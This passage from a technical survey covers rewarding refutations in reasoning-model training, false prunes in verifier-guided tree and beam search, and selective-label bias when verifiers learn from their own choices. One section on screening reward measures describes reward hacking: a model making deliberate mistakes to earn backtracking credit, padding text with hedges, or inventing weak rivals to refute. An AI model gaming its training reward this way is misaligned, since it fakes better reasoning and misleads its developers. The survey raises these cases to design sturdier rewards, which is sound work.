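*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training reward. The method divides a long chain of thought into stages. After each stage, it makes the model stop and give its best answer, and estimates how often that answer is right. The stage's *progress reward* is the change in this success rate since the previous stage, and training adds it to the ordinary reward for the final answer.

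Suppose the model always names the explanation it considers most likely, which is A before the test and B after refuting A. If B is the true fault, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 and the test gets a reward of 1. If C or D is the true fault, both answers are wrong and the reward is 0, even though the refutation was sound. B has a probability of 0.5 after the refutation, so the average reward is 0.5, which matches the table. If A is the true fault and the model refuted it by mistake, the success rate drops from 1 to 0 and the reward is −1.

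The timing of credit can also be misleading. If C is true, the model might refute A and switch to B, then refute B and switch to C. The second refutation gets all the credit, although the model needed both. A model that sampled its answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them would spread the credit more evenly. Its success rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.33 after the first refutation and to 0.67 after the second.

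This reward can distinguish a helpful refutation from a harmful one, but only with a checkable outcome.

### Failed attempts before a success

A model can also learn by making several complete attempts at the same problem. In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) compare the model's first answer with the known solution. If the answer is wrong, they keep the attempt in the model's context, tell the model that it is wrong, and ask it to try something else. They aim to minimise the expected number of failures before the first success.

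Let *q*ₘ be the chance that attempt *m* succeeds if all earlier ones failed, and *α*ₘ the chance that the model needs that attempt. If attempt *m* fails as well, *c*ₘ is the expected number of further attempts up to and including the first success. With *τ* as the number of the first successful attempt, the best direction in which to adjust the model is

$$-\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\tau-1] = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\alpha_m\,c_m\,\nabla q_m$$

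An attempt's chance of success thus matters more when the model is likely to need it and when failing would be costly.

To turn this into a simple rule, Dao and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that nothing about a wrong attempt affects later attempts' chance of success except that it was wrong. The second is that *c*ₘ is the same after every failure. Under these assumptions, each attempt should get credit only for its own result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, whatever comes after it.

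The first assumption is that a failed attempt can't help through what it established, which leaves it nothing to earn credit for. Dao and colleagues call this assumption overly conservative and adopt it because it simplifies the derivation. The zero credit for failed attempts therefore follows from the assumption and isn't evidence about whether ruling something out deserves a reward.

The second assumption holds if every retry has the same chance of success, but not if each failure eliminates an option. If a technician tries repairs for A, B, C and D in turn, the chances of success are 0.4, 0.5, 0.67 and 1. The expected number of further attempts is 1.67 after the first failure, 1.33 after the second and 1 after the third. The paper's appendix raises a related concern about multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where being told that an answer is wrong leaves fewer options. The model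 can then do better on the retry without reasoning better.

ReAPO builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares the answers a model gives to the same problem. ReAPO pools all the attempts at a problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four first attempts succeed, the two failures are retried, and one retry succeeds. Three of the six attempts are right, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. The failed attempt before the successful retry gets the same −1 as the one before the failed retry.

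Dao and colleagues compared giving each attempt its own reward with giving one reward to the whole series. Under the shared reward, a failure followed by a success earned the same credit as the success. Separate rewards worked better for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. This is good evidence against rewarding failures just because a success followed. The comparison doesn't test a reward for valid refutations, because the shared reward also goes to careless first attempts that ruled nothing out.

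ReAPO raised average first-attempt accuracy across seven mathematics and science test sets from 28.8% with ordinary GRPO to 31.0% for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 21.1% to 22.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain may come from generating more attempts. In a single run with the smaller model, GRPO with twice as many independent answers matched ReAPO at 22.1%, although ReAPO generated about 20% to 30% fewer tokens.

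A separate experiment on 30 competition problems suggests that failed attempts help later ones. When a model retried once after each failed first attempt, it needed about 1,200 responses to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts. But on the retry, the model could use both the text of the failed attempt and the information that it was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

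### Confident failures and uncertain ones

ReAPO spreads an attempt's penalty evenly over its tokens. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the penalty with the model's certainty at each token. It also uses entropy, but here entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which is high when several continuations are about equally likely.

Their reason is that confident failures tend to recur. They took 20 moderately difficult problems for each of two models and chose two right and two wrong answers for each problem. From each answer, they picked one high-confidence passage and one low-confidence passage. They then restarted the model just before each passage and sampled 64 continuations.

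| Model and original answer | Right after restarting at a confident passage | Right after restarting at an uncertain passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, wrong answer | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, wrong answer | 3.2% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, right answer | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, right answer | 62.5% | 41.8% |

The model was two to five times as likely to recover from a wrong answer when it restarted from a passage where it had been uncertain rather than confident. But it was less likely to repeat a right answer when it restarted from an uncertain passage. It could also recover from a wrong answer by restarting from a confident passage if it departed from its preferred continuation.

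The resulting method, *entropic advantage policy optimisation* (EAPO), multiplies the credit at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\kappa s h_t}}{\text{mean of } e^{\kappa s h} \text{ over the response}}$$

where *h* is the uncertainty scaled from 0 to 1, *s* is +1 for a response with positive credit and −1 for one with negative credit, and *κ* controls the strength of the effect. Take a failed response with one fully confident token, one very uncertain token, a credit of −1 and *κ* set to 1. The confident token gets about −1.46 and the uncertain one about −0.54. In a successful response, the uncertain token gets the larger reward.

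EAPO keeps no record of past failures. "Repeated failure" here means a confident passage in a wrong response that, judging by the restarts, the model would probably write again. An uncertain wrong turn gets a smaller penalty, which helps preserve alternatives, but it never gets a positive reward for ruling something out.

The rule can also penalise a good refutation heavily. Suppose the model correctly and confidently refutes A, then hesitates between B and C and chooses the wrong one. The whole response gets negative credit, and the largest penalties fall on the confident text, including the refutation. Rewards from other responses that contain the same refutation and end correctly may offset this, but on a hard problem there may be few such responses.

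EAPO still improved overall accuracy. Across six mathematics sets, the four-billion-parameter base model averaged 31.0% with EAPO and 24.5% with ordinary GRPO, and the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0% with EAPO and 26.8% with GRPO. These gains reflect changes to the treatment of both successes and failures, and Yeo and colleagues report benefits from each.

### Counting explicit eliminations

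Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, measure elimination much more directly. They study *abductive reasoning*, which means finding the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence, as in the machine example. Their reward is the average of three scores:

- *Correctness* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- *Coverage* is the share of details in the evidence that the reasoning explicitly connects to its explanation.
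- *Direction* is 1 if the reasoning moves from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 for a mixture.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges coverage and direction during training. None of the three scores rewards ruling out a rival. The team counted eliminations afterwards in the reasoning of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and averaged the counts over ten held-out problem sets.

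| Training | Explicit eliminations per chain |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.79 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.97 |
| All three rewards | 1.29 |

To count as an elimination, a passage must give a specific reason against an alternative, not merely state that it is wrong. In one example, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling. The trained model's output rules out a wish on a shooting star, because Brad would then have been looking up at the sky, and gives the answer that he made a wish with a penny.

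The averages combine quite different results across tasks. With the full reward, eliminations per chain rose from 0.7 to 1.8 on stories like Brad's but stayed at 0.6 on labelling emotions. On medical questions, correctness training alone lowered the count from 0.9 to 0.7, while the full reward raised it to 1.3. Rewarding only right answers can therefore lead a model to rule out fewer alternatives, even if its accuracy rises slightly, as it did on the medical questions.

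The increase under the full reward is surprising because the direction score penalizes a standard form of refutation. A technician might reason, "If the power supply had failed, the voltage would be low, but it is normal." The evaluation's instructions count this as an elimination, but the direction judge's instructions treat assuming an explanation and checking its predictions as a logical flaw. The model may have learned to phrase eliminations so that they start from the evidence. The coverage score may also have raised the number of eliminations by encouraging the model to discuss more details, since the counts are not adjusted for length.

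Gemini 3 Flash counted the eliminations, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgements. It looked for a reason grounded in the case but had no separate step for checking that the reason was valid. Under its instructions, it could also count passages that marked an alternative as less plausible, which is weaker than refuting it. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge some circularity too, because language models supplied both the training scores and the evaluation. The rise from 0.79 to 1.29 therefore shows that the model wrote more passages that look like eliminations, but not how many of them were sound.

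### Why the count was not a reward

Before choosing their rewards, Salimi and colleagues screened the possible measures for usefulness and for the risk of *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score by changing the style or length of its reasoning without reasoning better. Their screening table rates each measure's usefulness separately for each of the seven training sets, but gives each measure a single rating for hacking risk.

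Coverage and direction were rewarded because they applied widely and seemed harder to inflate. Backtracking and expressions of uncertainty were used only for evaluation, because a model rewarded for backtracking could make mistakes on purpose and correct them, and one rewarded for uncertainty could add "perhaps" to every sentence.

The model could exploit a reward for each elimination in a similar way. It could invent weak rivals to refute, or split one rival into several versions and refute each. The judge is instructed to count a repeated elimination only once, but it would still count different versions of the same idea separately.

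Using divergence as the reward would prevent some of this. Refuting a rival with a probability of 0.01 earns only about 0.01 bits. Splitting A into two versions with a probability of 0.2 each earns nothing extra, because refuting the first earns 0.32 bits and the second 0.42, which adds up to the same 0.74 bits as refuting A at once. However, the model must not be free to set the probabilities, or it could claim that an absurd explanation was 90% likely and earn 3.32 bits for rejecting it.

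A written elimination may also have little to do with the model's choice. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) warn in *AbductionBench* that written reasoning is not a faithful record of what happens inside a model. In one of their tasks, eight language models had to identify who was behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns. The models rarely changed their first answer. Some were presumably right the first time, but a model that seldom changes its answer could keep writing refutations of the alternatives without using any of them to choose.

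The same paper finds that, in interactive tasks such as medical diagnosis, correct final answers tend to be more common when the first question is relevant. But the judge rated relevance against the known answer, so a question that excluded a tempting but wrong diagnosis could have counted as irrelevant. That would hide the benefit of ruling it out.

### When a refutation deserves credit

Credit for a refutation is sound if the refutation is valid, new and relevant to the decision. Validity depends on both the observation and the inference. For example, a normal voltage reading rules out a failed power supply only if the meter is accurate and a failed supply would always produce an abnormal voltage. Someone or something other than the model that wrote the refutation should check both. If the check often rules out viable explanations, the reward can do more harm than good.

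A refutation is new if it excludes something the search had not already excluded. Refuting A again should earn nothing, even in different words or on another branch. If the voltage reading also rules out C, the refutation earns credit for both. Only B and D then remain, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is 1.32 bits instead of 0.74. A later refutation of C adds nothing.

Relevance depends on which repairs the technician can make. Suppose B and C require the same repair. That repair has a 0.5 chance of working before any test, and testing A would raise the chance of choosing the right repair to 0.9. A further test to distinguish B from C could be valid, new and quite informative, but it would earn no credit because the repair would be the same for both.

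Credit for ruling out an explanation has to stay separate from the value of the branch. If a sound test refutes the hypothesis that A is the fault, the decision to run the test may deserve a reward, but the hypothesis still has a value of zero. If a trainer adds the reward to that value, the verifier will learn to give a refuted explanation a high score, and later searches may return to it. Scoring the test separately lets the policy learn to look for refutations without training the verifier to score dead branches highly.

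## Viable branches pruned by mistake

Pruning a viable branch is a *false prune*, and its harm depends on how the developer treats pruned branches in training. If the developer discards the branch, the policy loses a good example. If the developer keeps the branch in the training text, the policy learns to turn back from a position it could have solved. Labeling the branch as negative trains the verifier to reject good steps, and giving credit for ruling it out rewards a wrong elimination. A developer would therefore want to know how many pruned branches were viable before deciding how to treat them.

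### Measuring viability when the answer is known

For a small puzzle, a program can work out whether a position is viable. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step "10 − 4 = 6" leaves 6, 9 and 13. The program can combine any of three pairs first, with at most six results per pair, and then combine the last two numbers in at most six ways, which gives at most 108 calculations to try. One of them is 6 × (13 − 9) = 24, so a search that dropped this position made a false prune.

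*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies exact tests like this to three kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, its program tries the remaining arithmetic. In logic grids, where the solver works out who lives in which house, the program compares the position with the puzzle's only solution. In planning problems, it runs a planner from the current position to see whether the goal is still reachable.

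Most mathematics problems have no such test, so researchers rely on rollouts. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, count a path as valid if at least one rollout reaches the known answer, using 4 rollouts per path on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. This test makes the same errors as rollout labels. With four rollouts, it would miss 66% of the viable paths that the policy finishes correctly one time in ten.

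Final accuracy is a much weaker guide, because a false prune changes the result only if no other branch reaches the answer. *Chopping Trees* drops sibling steps with similar wording. With the small Qwen model, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.5% on GSM8K but only from 58.6% to 58.2% on 500 competition problems. These figures don't measure how many distinct, workable steps the method removed, and the paper acknowledges that it may understate the losses.

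All of these measurements need a known answer or a program that can recognise a solution, so estimating false prunes without either requires a different method.

### When a search keeps no viable path

Yu and colleagues studied beam search with two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. Like the breadth-first search in the Game of 24, beam search keeps only the few best-scoring paths at each step. The verifier that scored the paths was either a value model or a process reward model trained to judge individual steps.

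The first analysis covered failed searches in which the value model chose 8 of 64 candidates at each step. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending on the policy and the problems, the search had viable candidates at some step and kept none of them. In the others, the policy failed to propose a viable candidate. These percentages are approximate because they rely on the rollout test, but most of the failures seem to come from the value model's poor selection.

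A second test looked only at the first step and raised the number of candidates up to 256. With more candidates, more problems had at least one viable option, so a perfect verifier would have kept a viable path on more of them. With the real verifiers, the share of problems that kept a viable path rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping up to 16 candidates narrowed the gap between the real verifiers and a perfect one but didn't close it.

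One reason is that extra candidates bring extra chances for a dead path to get a high score by mistake. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) puts a lower bound on this risk. If scoring errors are independent and the search keeps *w* paths, then for any cutoff score *a*

$$P(\text{no viable path kept}) \ge P(\text{all viable scores} \le a)\times P(\text{at least } w \text{ dead scores} > a)$$

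Suppose the only viable candidate has a 50% chance of scoring below the cutoff, and each dead candidate has a 5% chance of scoring above it. If the search keeps 8 of 64 candidates, the bound is under 1%. If it keeps 8 of 256, still with only one viable candidate, the bound is 47%. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but it has four times as many dead candidates to reject in the second. Hard problems are the most likely to have a single viable path among hundreds, and Yu and colleagues found that selection failures were most common where viable paths were rarest.

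### Search compared with repeated sampling

The same weakness appears when search is compared with repeated sampling, which generates whole solutions and prunes nothing. Yu and colleagues let each method produce the same number of finished solutions and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. The table shows search's lead over sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. For the last column, the policy and verifier were trained only on levels 1 to 4.

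| Verifier and finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 solution | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 solution | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

At all difficulty levels, search is ahead of sampling with one solution but behind with 32, and the deficit is generally larger on harder problems. On MATH as a whole, sampling overtook the search guided by the value model at only four solutions.

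Search did worse despite using more computation, generating about eight continuations for every step it kept. But false prunes may not explain the whole gap. Solutions that survive a beam search often share their early steps, so 32 of them vary less than 32 independent solutions, even if the verifier has made no mistakes. The scoring also assumes that someone can recognise a right answer among the 32.

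Yu and colleagues then relied less on the verifier. Instead of always keeping the top scorers, the search drew candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. When the draw was close to uniform, the share of steps at which the search kept a viable path rose by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on the unseen level 5 problems. The verifier's ranking was therefore worse than nearly random selection at keeping at least one viable path. The test measured survival at individual steps, so it doesn't establish that the search would solve more problems.

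Preference pairs taken from a search that kept no viable path would mark its dead survivors as better than the viable candidates it dropped.

### How false prunes compound

A long solution gives the verifier many opportunities to make a fatal mistake. Phua and colleagues work out the odds for a search that never returns to a pruned branch. Suppose the path to a solution passes *M* checks, and at each one the verifier wrongly prunes the path with probability *a*, given that it has survived so far. The path survives the first check with probability 1 − *a*, the first two with probability (1 − *a*)², and all of them with probability

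$$P(\text{path survives}) = (1-a)^M$$

Even a low error rate per check can make a long search likely to lose a viable path. If the verifier wrongly prunes such a path at 5% of checks (*a* = 5%), the path has a 0.60 chance of surviving 10 checks and a 0.36 chance of surviving 20. For a 90% chance of survival, the error rate could be only about 0.5% over 20 checks, or about 0.1% over 100.

Pruning a viable branch removes the solution, whereas keeping a dead one delays it. If the search is exhaustive, has an unlimited budget and never prunes a viable branch, it will eventually finish with the dead branch and move on to the others. The extra work can't exceed the size of the dead parts of the tree that it explores.

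Phua and colleagues tested this difference on 3-SAT puzzles. They used an exact solver as the verifier and reversed some of its verdicts so that it either pruned viable positions or missed dead ones. The last column gives the formula's prediction for a single path with 20 checks.

| Error rate | Solved with false prunes | Solved with missed dead ends | Chance that one path survives false prunes |
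|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 100% | 36% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% | 12% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 1% |
| 30% | 17% | 100% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | under 0.1% |

The searches did much better than the single-path prediction because a puzzle can have several solutions and several routes to each. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly pruning a viable path, then at least one of five independent paths has an 89% chance of surviving 20 checks. But real paths usually share their first steps, so one early mistake can remove several at once.

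The column of 100s makes missed dead ends look less harmful than they are. The researchers reversed verdicts at random, so a verifier that missed half the dead positions would need two checks on average to catch a dead branch. But a learned verifier that misjudges one position may well misjudge the next for the same reason. In another experiment, the search had no learned verifier and turned back only when the solver code exposed a contradiction. It made no false prunes but solved only 32% of the puzzles within its token limit, compared with 100% when an exact solver identified every dead end early.

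Keeping a dead branch in the beam also does harm, because it takes a place that a viable path could have had. Pruning a viable branch is worse than keeping a dead one, but the difference shrinks as the search budget or the beam gets smaller.

A mistaken prune can also affect other branches when a search reuses its refutations, as in clause learning. *CORE* (2026) guarantees that its search will find a solution if one exists, but only under several conditions. Two of these are that the verifier never rejects the beginning of a valid solution and that every recorded conflict is sound. A single false conflict could close every branch that contains the same choices, including branches the search has not yet opened.

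### False prunes within one chain of thought

A reasoning model can also abandon a viable branch within a single chain. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens and what follows. They collected 11,718 chains from Qwen3-8B on logic grids, the Game of 24 and planning problems. A second language model labelled each step by type, such as deriving a result, making an assumption, checking or rejecting. A fixed program then turned the labels into a tree and tested whether each position was viable.

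The study separates two kinds of false prune. In a *false rejection*, the model rules out a viable hypothesis for a false reason. In an *abandonment*, it leaves a viable branch without ruling it out. For example, given 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model considers 12 × 2 but doesn't find a way to make 2 from the other numbers. After a few more lines it tries 12 − 8 instead, although 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) would have made 24.

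The *extended cost* of either event is the share of the chain's tokens that the model writes before it returns to the branch, or before the chain ends if it never returns. The *odds ratio* compares the odds of a wrong answer in chains with and without such an event, matched for length and task. A value of 1 means no difference.

| | False rejection | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with at least one | 30% | 47% |
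| Median extended cost | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| Odds ratio for a wrong answer (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.76–0.99) | 1.07 (0.95–1.20) |
| Model later returns, logic grids | 21% | 43% |
| Model later returns, Game of 24 | 18% | 71% |
| Model later returns, planning | 1.5% | 22% |

Li and colleagues conclude that these mistakes increase token use rather than reduce accuracy. The figures give this some support, but they don't measure cause and effect. The extended token count includes useful work on other branches. When the model never returns to the abandoned branch, the count also depends on how early in the chain the model abandoned it.

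The odds ratios could understate the harm from false prunes. If a false prune makes a chain longer, and longer chains fail more often, then comparing chains of equal length removes part of the prune's effect. The ratios also leave out chains that hit the token limit, which outnumbered wrong answers 783 to 82 on the logic grids. A long detour after a false prune might be expected to cause this kind of failure by using up tokens.

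Some of the flagged events may also not have been mistakes. Four language-model researchers reviewed a sample and confirmed only 14 of the 44 flags (32%) for abandoned branches or subgoals on which they reached a decision. The text often doesn't reveal whether a branch could still succeed, so when the reviewers couldn't decide, Li and colleagues showed them the program's own viability result. Some disagreements may come from reviewers missing a solution that the program had found, and others from the program misreading a chain. Either way, the 20.8% counts events that reviewers confirmed only about a third of the time. Flags for false rejections may be more reliable, since reviewers confirmed 8 of 11 in a group that also included other false verdicts, but that sample is very small.

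Simpler ways of detecting premature switches did no better. One method flags steps containing words such as "alternatively". The reviewers confirmed 12 of its 44 flags (27%), which is close to ARBOR's rate. Half of the flagged steps left a branch that was already dead, so penalising those words in training would discourage justified backtracking about as often as premature switching.

Li and colleagues also describe a process reward model misjudging a retraction. In a logic grid, the reasoning model assumed one case and then wrote a step that contradicted the assumption. The reward model missed that step but flagged the later one that correctly ruled the case out. A search that pruned low-scoring steps would have dropped the chain just as it recovered. Across a larger sample, the reviewers confirmed only 4 of the reward model's 43 flags as errors. However, the reward model had trained on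 mathematics, and the test required it to flag the lowest-scoring 1% to 2% of steps in every chain, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on its own kind of problem.

The most damaging case in the study is abandoning a finished solution. In the Game of 24, 31% of the failing chains had reached a complete, correct solution at some step. Instead of accepting it, the model kept looking for alternatives, then gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

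### How a search recovers

A model reasoning in a chain of thought can recover after wrongly rejecting a viable hypothesis, because the hypothesis is still in its context and the model can propose it again. Beam search deletes a pruned branch, so it can recover only if a surviving branch reaches a solution.

To see how much returning helps, suppose that a search goes back to a wrongly pruned branch with probability *r*, in time to finish it. Each check then loses the path only if the verifier makes a mistake and the search doesn't return, so the survival formula becomes

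$$P(\text{path survives}) = \big(1-a(1-r)\big)^M$$

If each check wrongly prunes a viable branch 5% of the time and the model never returns to abandoned branches, a viable branch has a 0.36 chance of surviving 20 checks. The chance rises to 0.74 if the model returns to 71% of them, as Qwen3-8B did with abandoned branches in the Game of 24. But across all three tasks, Qwen3-8B returned to only 5% of the branches it had wrongly rejected, and at that rate the chance is 0.38.

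Returning to wrongly rejected branches therefore can't explain why false rejections so rarely went with wrong answers. More often, the model must have reached the answer by another route. In the Game of 24, it can often reach the same solution by taking the steps in a different order. A logic grid has only one solution, which includes any viable hypothesis, so a model that has rejected such a hypothesis must eventually derive it again to solve the grid. When the model rebuilt a result it had wrongly ruled out, it used that result in the reasoning behind its final answer in 33% of cases on the logic grids, but in only 2% in the Game of 24.

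Returning to rejected branches usually wastes effort, because most rejections are correct. When the model resumed a branch it had ruled out, that branch could not lead to a solution 91% of the time on the logic grids and 78% of the time in the Game of 24. The context that lets the model return to a branch can also distort its later decisions, through the history entanglement that Phua and colleagues describe.

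Monte Carlo tree search lies between these two cases. Its exploration bonus can return the search to a step with a poor record, so a mistaken prune is permanent only if the budget runs out first. Suppose C is the true explanation for the faulty machine, but the verifier gives it a low score. A beam search that deletes C can't find the fault. A Monte Carlo search may return to C once its results for B are poor enough, and a model writing a single chain may reconsider C after finding a problem with B.

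Developers often train the policy on the full text of chains that end in a right answer, including chains that rejected a viable branch by mistake and then recovered. False rejections did not make a wrong answer more likely in chains of the same length, so filtering by final answer will leave many of them in the training data. The policy then learns to write false reasons for rejecting viable branches.

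## What the verifier learns when no outcome can be checked

Filtering by final answer removes chains that end in a wrong answer, but it lets some false rejections into the training data. It also works only when the correct answers are known. When they aren't, the next verifier is trained on the search's own decisions. How much harm this does depends on whether anyone can check the branches the search kept.

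Sometimes a technician can try the repair the search recommends and see whether the machine runs, but never tries the repairs for explanations the search dropped. This is the *selective labels* problem, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in 2017. People see the true result only for cases an earlier decision let through. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of bail. If a judge refuses it, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done after release.

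In other cases the technician can't try any repair. Even the label on the adopted explanation is then only the verifier's opinion.

### One hundred branches

Suppose a search produces 100 branches, of which 30 are viable, and the verifier sorts them like this:

| | Viable | Dead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Pruned | 6 | 60 | 66 |

The verifier judged 84 branches correctly, keeping 24 viable ones and pruning 60 dead ones. It wrongly pruned 6 of the 30 viable branches, or 20%.

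Discarding the pruned branches leaves a training set in which 71% of branches are viable, compared with 30% in the whole pool. A policy that imitates this set learns from better examples than it usually produces. But a verifier trained on the same set, even with correct labels, learns to give a branch about a 70% chance of being viable. Only 6 of the 66 discarded branches (9%) are viable.

If the developer keeps the whole search as text, the policy learns to turn back at 66 points, including 6 from which it could still have reached a solution.

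Negative labelling teaches the verifier that the 6 viable branches the search abandoned are bad. If someone has checked the kept branches, the other 94 of the 100 labels are correct. If nobody has, the 10 dead branches the search kept are wrongly labelled good, and only 84 labels are correct.

Finally, suppose the search produces a claimed refutation for every branch it prunes and the developer credits them all. Only six of the 66 rewards (9%) then go to false refutations. But true and false refutations earn the same reward, so the false share may grow if false ones are easier to write.

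### Checking only the kept branches

Suppose a check shows for certain whether each kept branch was viable. (Real checks are weaker, since a viable branch can still end in a wrong answer.) The developer learns that 24 were viable and 10 were dead, but nothing about the 66 abandoned branches. The viable share of the pool could therefore be anywhere from 24%, if those 66 are all dead, to 90%, if they are all viable, and checking the kept branches more carefully can't narrow this range.

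The number of false prunes is just as uncertain. The verifier may have kept every viable branch in the pool or only 24 of 90 (27%). The developer knows that 71% of the kept branches were viable, but a much stricter verifier could reach the same figure while pruning 18 of 30 viable branches, if it kept the other 12 and 5 dead ones.

A more exact answer requires further assumptions, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes two. *Missing at random* means that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case is checked is unrelated to its true result. *Overlap* means that every kind of case has some chance of being checked.

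If the verifier reads only the text of a branch and the developer has saved that text, missing at random is a reasonable assumption, because nothing outside the text affected the decision. Overlap is the problem. A branch that scores below a fixed cutoff has no chance of a check, and the next verifier can only guess about such branches from the ones above the cutoff. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this objection to the standard statistical corrections. If *X* is what the model sees, *Y* the true result and *D* = 1 the decision that reveals it, a model trained on the revealed results estimates

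$$P(Y \mid X, D=1) \quad\text{instead of}\quad P(Y \mid X)$$

One proposal for filling the gap amounts to selective negative labelling. Where experts almost always make the same decision about a kind of case, the developer accepts that decision as the true label. The researchers tested this on child-maltreatment hotline records, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The method made no difference to overall accuracy on the real data. It helped considerably on partly artificial data, but there the researchers had defined the experts' confident rejections as correct.

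The idea works only if consistency is a sign of knowledge. That may be fair when many experienced people judge cases separately, but a single verifier that always scores some kind of branch low is perfectly consistent whether or not it is right.

### Untested cases recorded as negative

Medical records contain a close parallel to negative labels on pruned branches. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study data in which a patient who never had a test counts as healthy. If *y* is 1 for a patient who has the disease and *t* is 1 for a patient who had the test, the recorded label is

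$$\tilde y = y \times t$$

The label therefore mixes how common the disease is with how often doctors look for it. Chang and Wiens note that doctors undertest women for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on the records may recommend testing women less often.

A search can create the same bias between methods of solving a problem. Suppose 30% of algebraic branches and 30% of geometric branches are viable. The search keeps half of the algebraic branches and a tenth of the geometric ones, regardless of viability, and someone checks the kept branches. If the pruned branches are all labeled negative, 15% of algebraic branches and 3% of geometric ones get a positive label. The next verifier learns to rate algebra as five times as promising. If it then prunes more of the geometric branches, the gap will widen in the next round of labels.

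Training only on the checked cases avoids these false negatives but can produce a different error. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from only those patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. The models had to predict which patients would then need a procedure to restore blood flow. The team measured how often a model ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, where guessing scores 0.5.

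The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, whom they ranked worse than chance would. Nobody knew which untested patients needed the procedure, so the team scored the models on serious heart events within 30 days instead. Some of the drop may come from that change in outcome.

The paper explains that a patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else, such as severe symptoms, worries the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be correlated with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal result as a sign of disease.

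In a search, this could happen when the decision to keep a branch uses evidence that isn't available to the next verifier. Suppose the search keeps all 100 neatly written branches, of which 40 are viable. Of 100 messy branches, 20 are viable, but the search keeps only the 10 that pass a separate calculation, and 9 of those are viable. If the training text omits the calculation, the verifier learns that messy branches are viable 90% of the time and neat ones 40%, even though messy branches are viable only half as often as neat ones in the whole pool.

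### A verifier that chooses its own training data

Doctors decide whom to test in these medical examples, but in a tree search the verifier often selects what to test and then learns from the results. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop in general form. A low-compute model scores possible actions, such as reasoning steps or tool calls, and a high-compute model carries out only those that score above a threshold. The low-compute model is then retrained on the results.

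If *p*cand(*i*) is how often a candidate *i* comes up and *e*(*i*) is the chance that the system carries it out, the cheap model trains on candidates in the proportions

$$p_{\text{train}}(i) \propto p_{\text{cand}}(i)\,e(i)$$

Candidates below the threshold have an *e* of zero, so they never appear in the training data. In the worst case, a good candidate gets a low score, the system never tries it, and no result corrects the score. Choosing more randomly among the candidates above the threshold doesn't help, since those below it still have no chance of being chosen.

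The loop can correct only scores that were too high, because it checks only the branches that were kept. In the example of 100 branches, checks reveal that 10 of the kept branches were dead, and retraining lowers the scores of branches like them. The 6 viable branches that were pruned are never checked, so their scores are not corrected. The verifier therefore becomes stricter, and some viable branches that resemble the 10 dead ones may fall below the cutoff next time.

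Wang and colleagues propose audits and reweighting to correct drift. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how far a real system drifts. They consider drift the problem in their framework that most needs theory.

### Labels that are only the verifier's opinions

If nobody checks the kept branches either, the share of viable branches in the pool could be anything from 0% to 100%. The only labels are the verifier's own decisions to keep 34 branches and prune 66.

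A successor trained on these decisions can learn to reproduce all of them. Its agreement with the verifier is then 100%, but it still judges 84 branches correctly. Testing it on held-out branches doesn't expose the problem if the same verifier labels them, because the successor could score 100% there too.

Training can also remove the teacher's doubts. Suppose the verifier gives a branch a 0.45 chance of being viable and prunes it because the cutoff is 0.5. The label records only the decision, so it is 0. For a predicted chance *p*, the usual training loss on that label is

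$$-\log(1-p)$$

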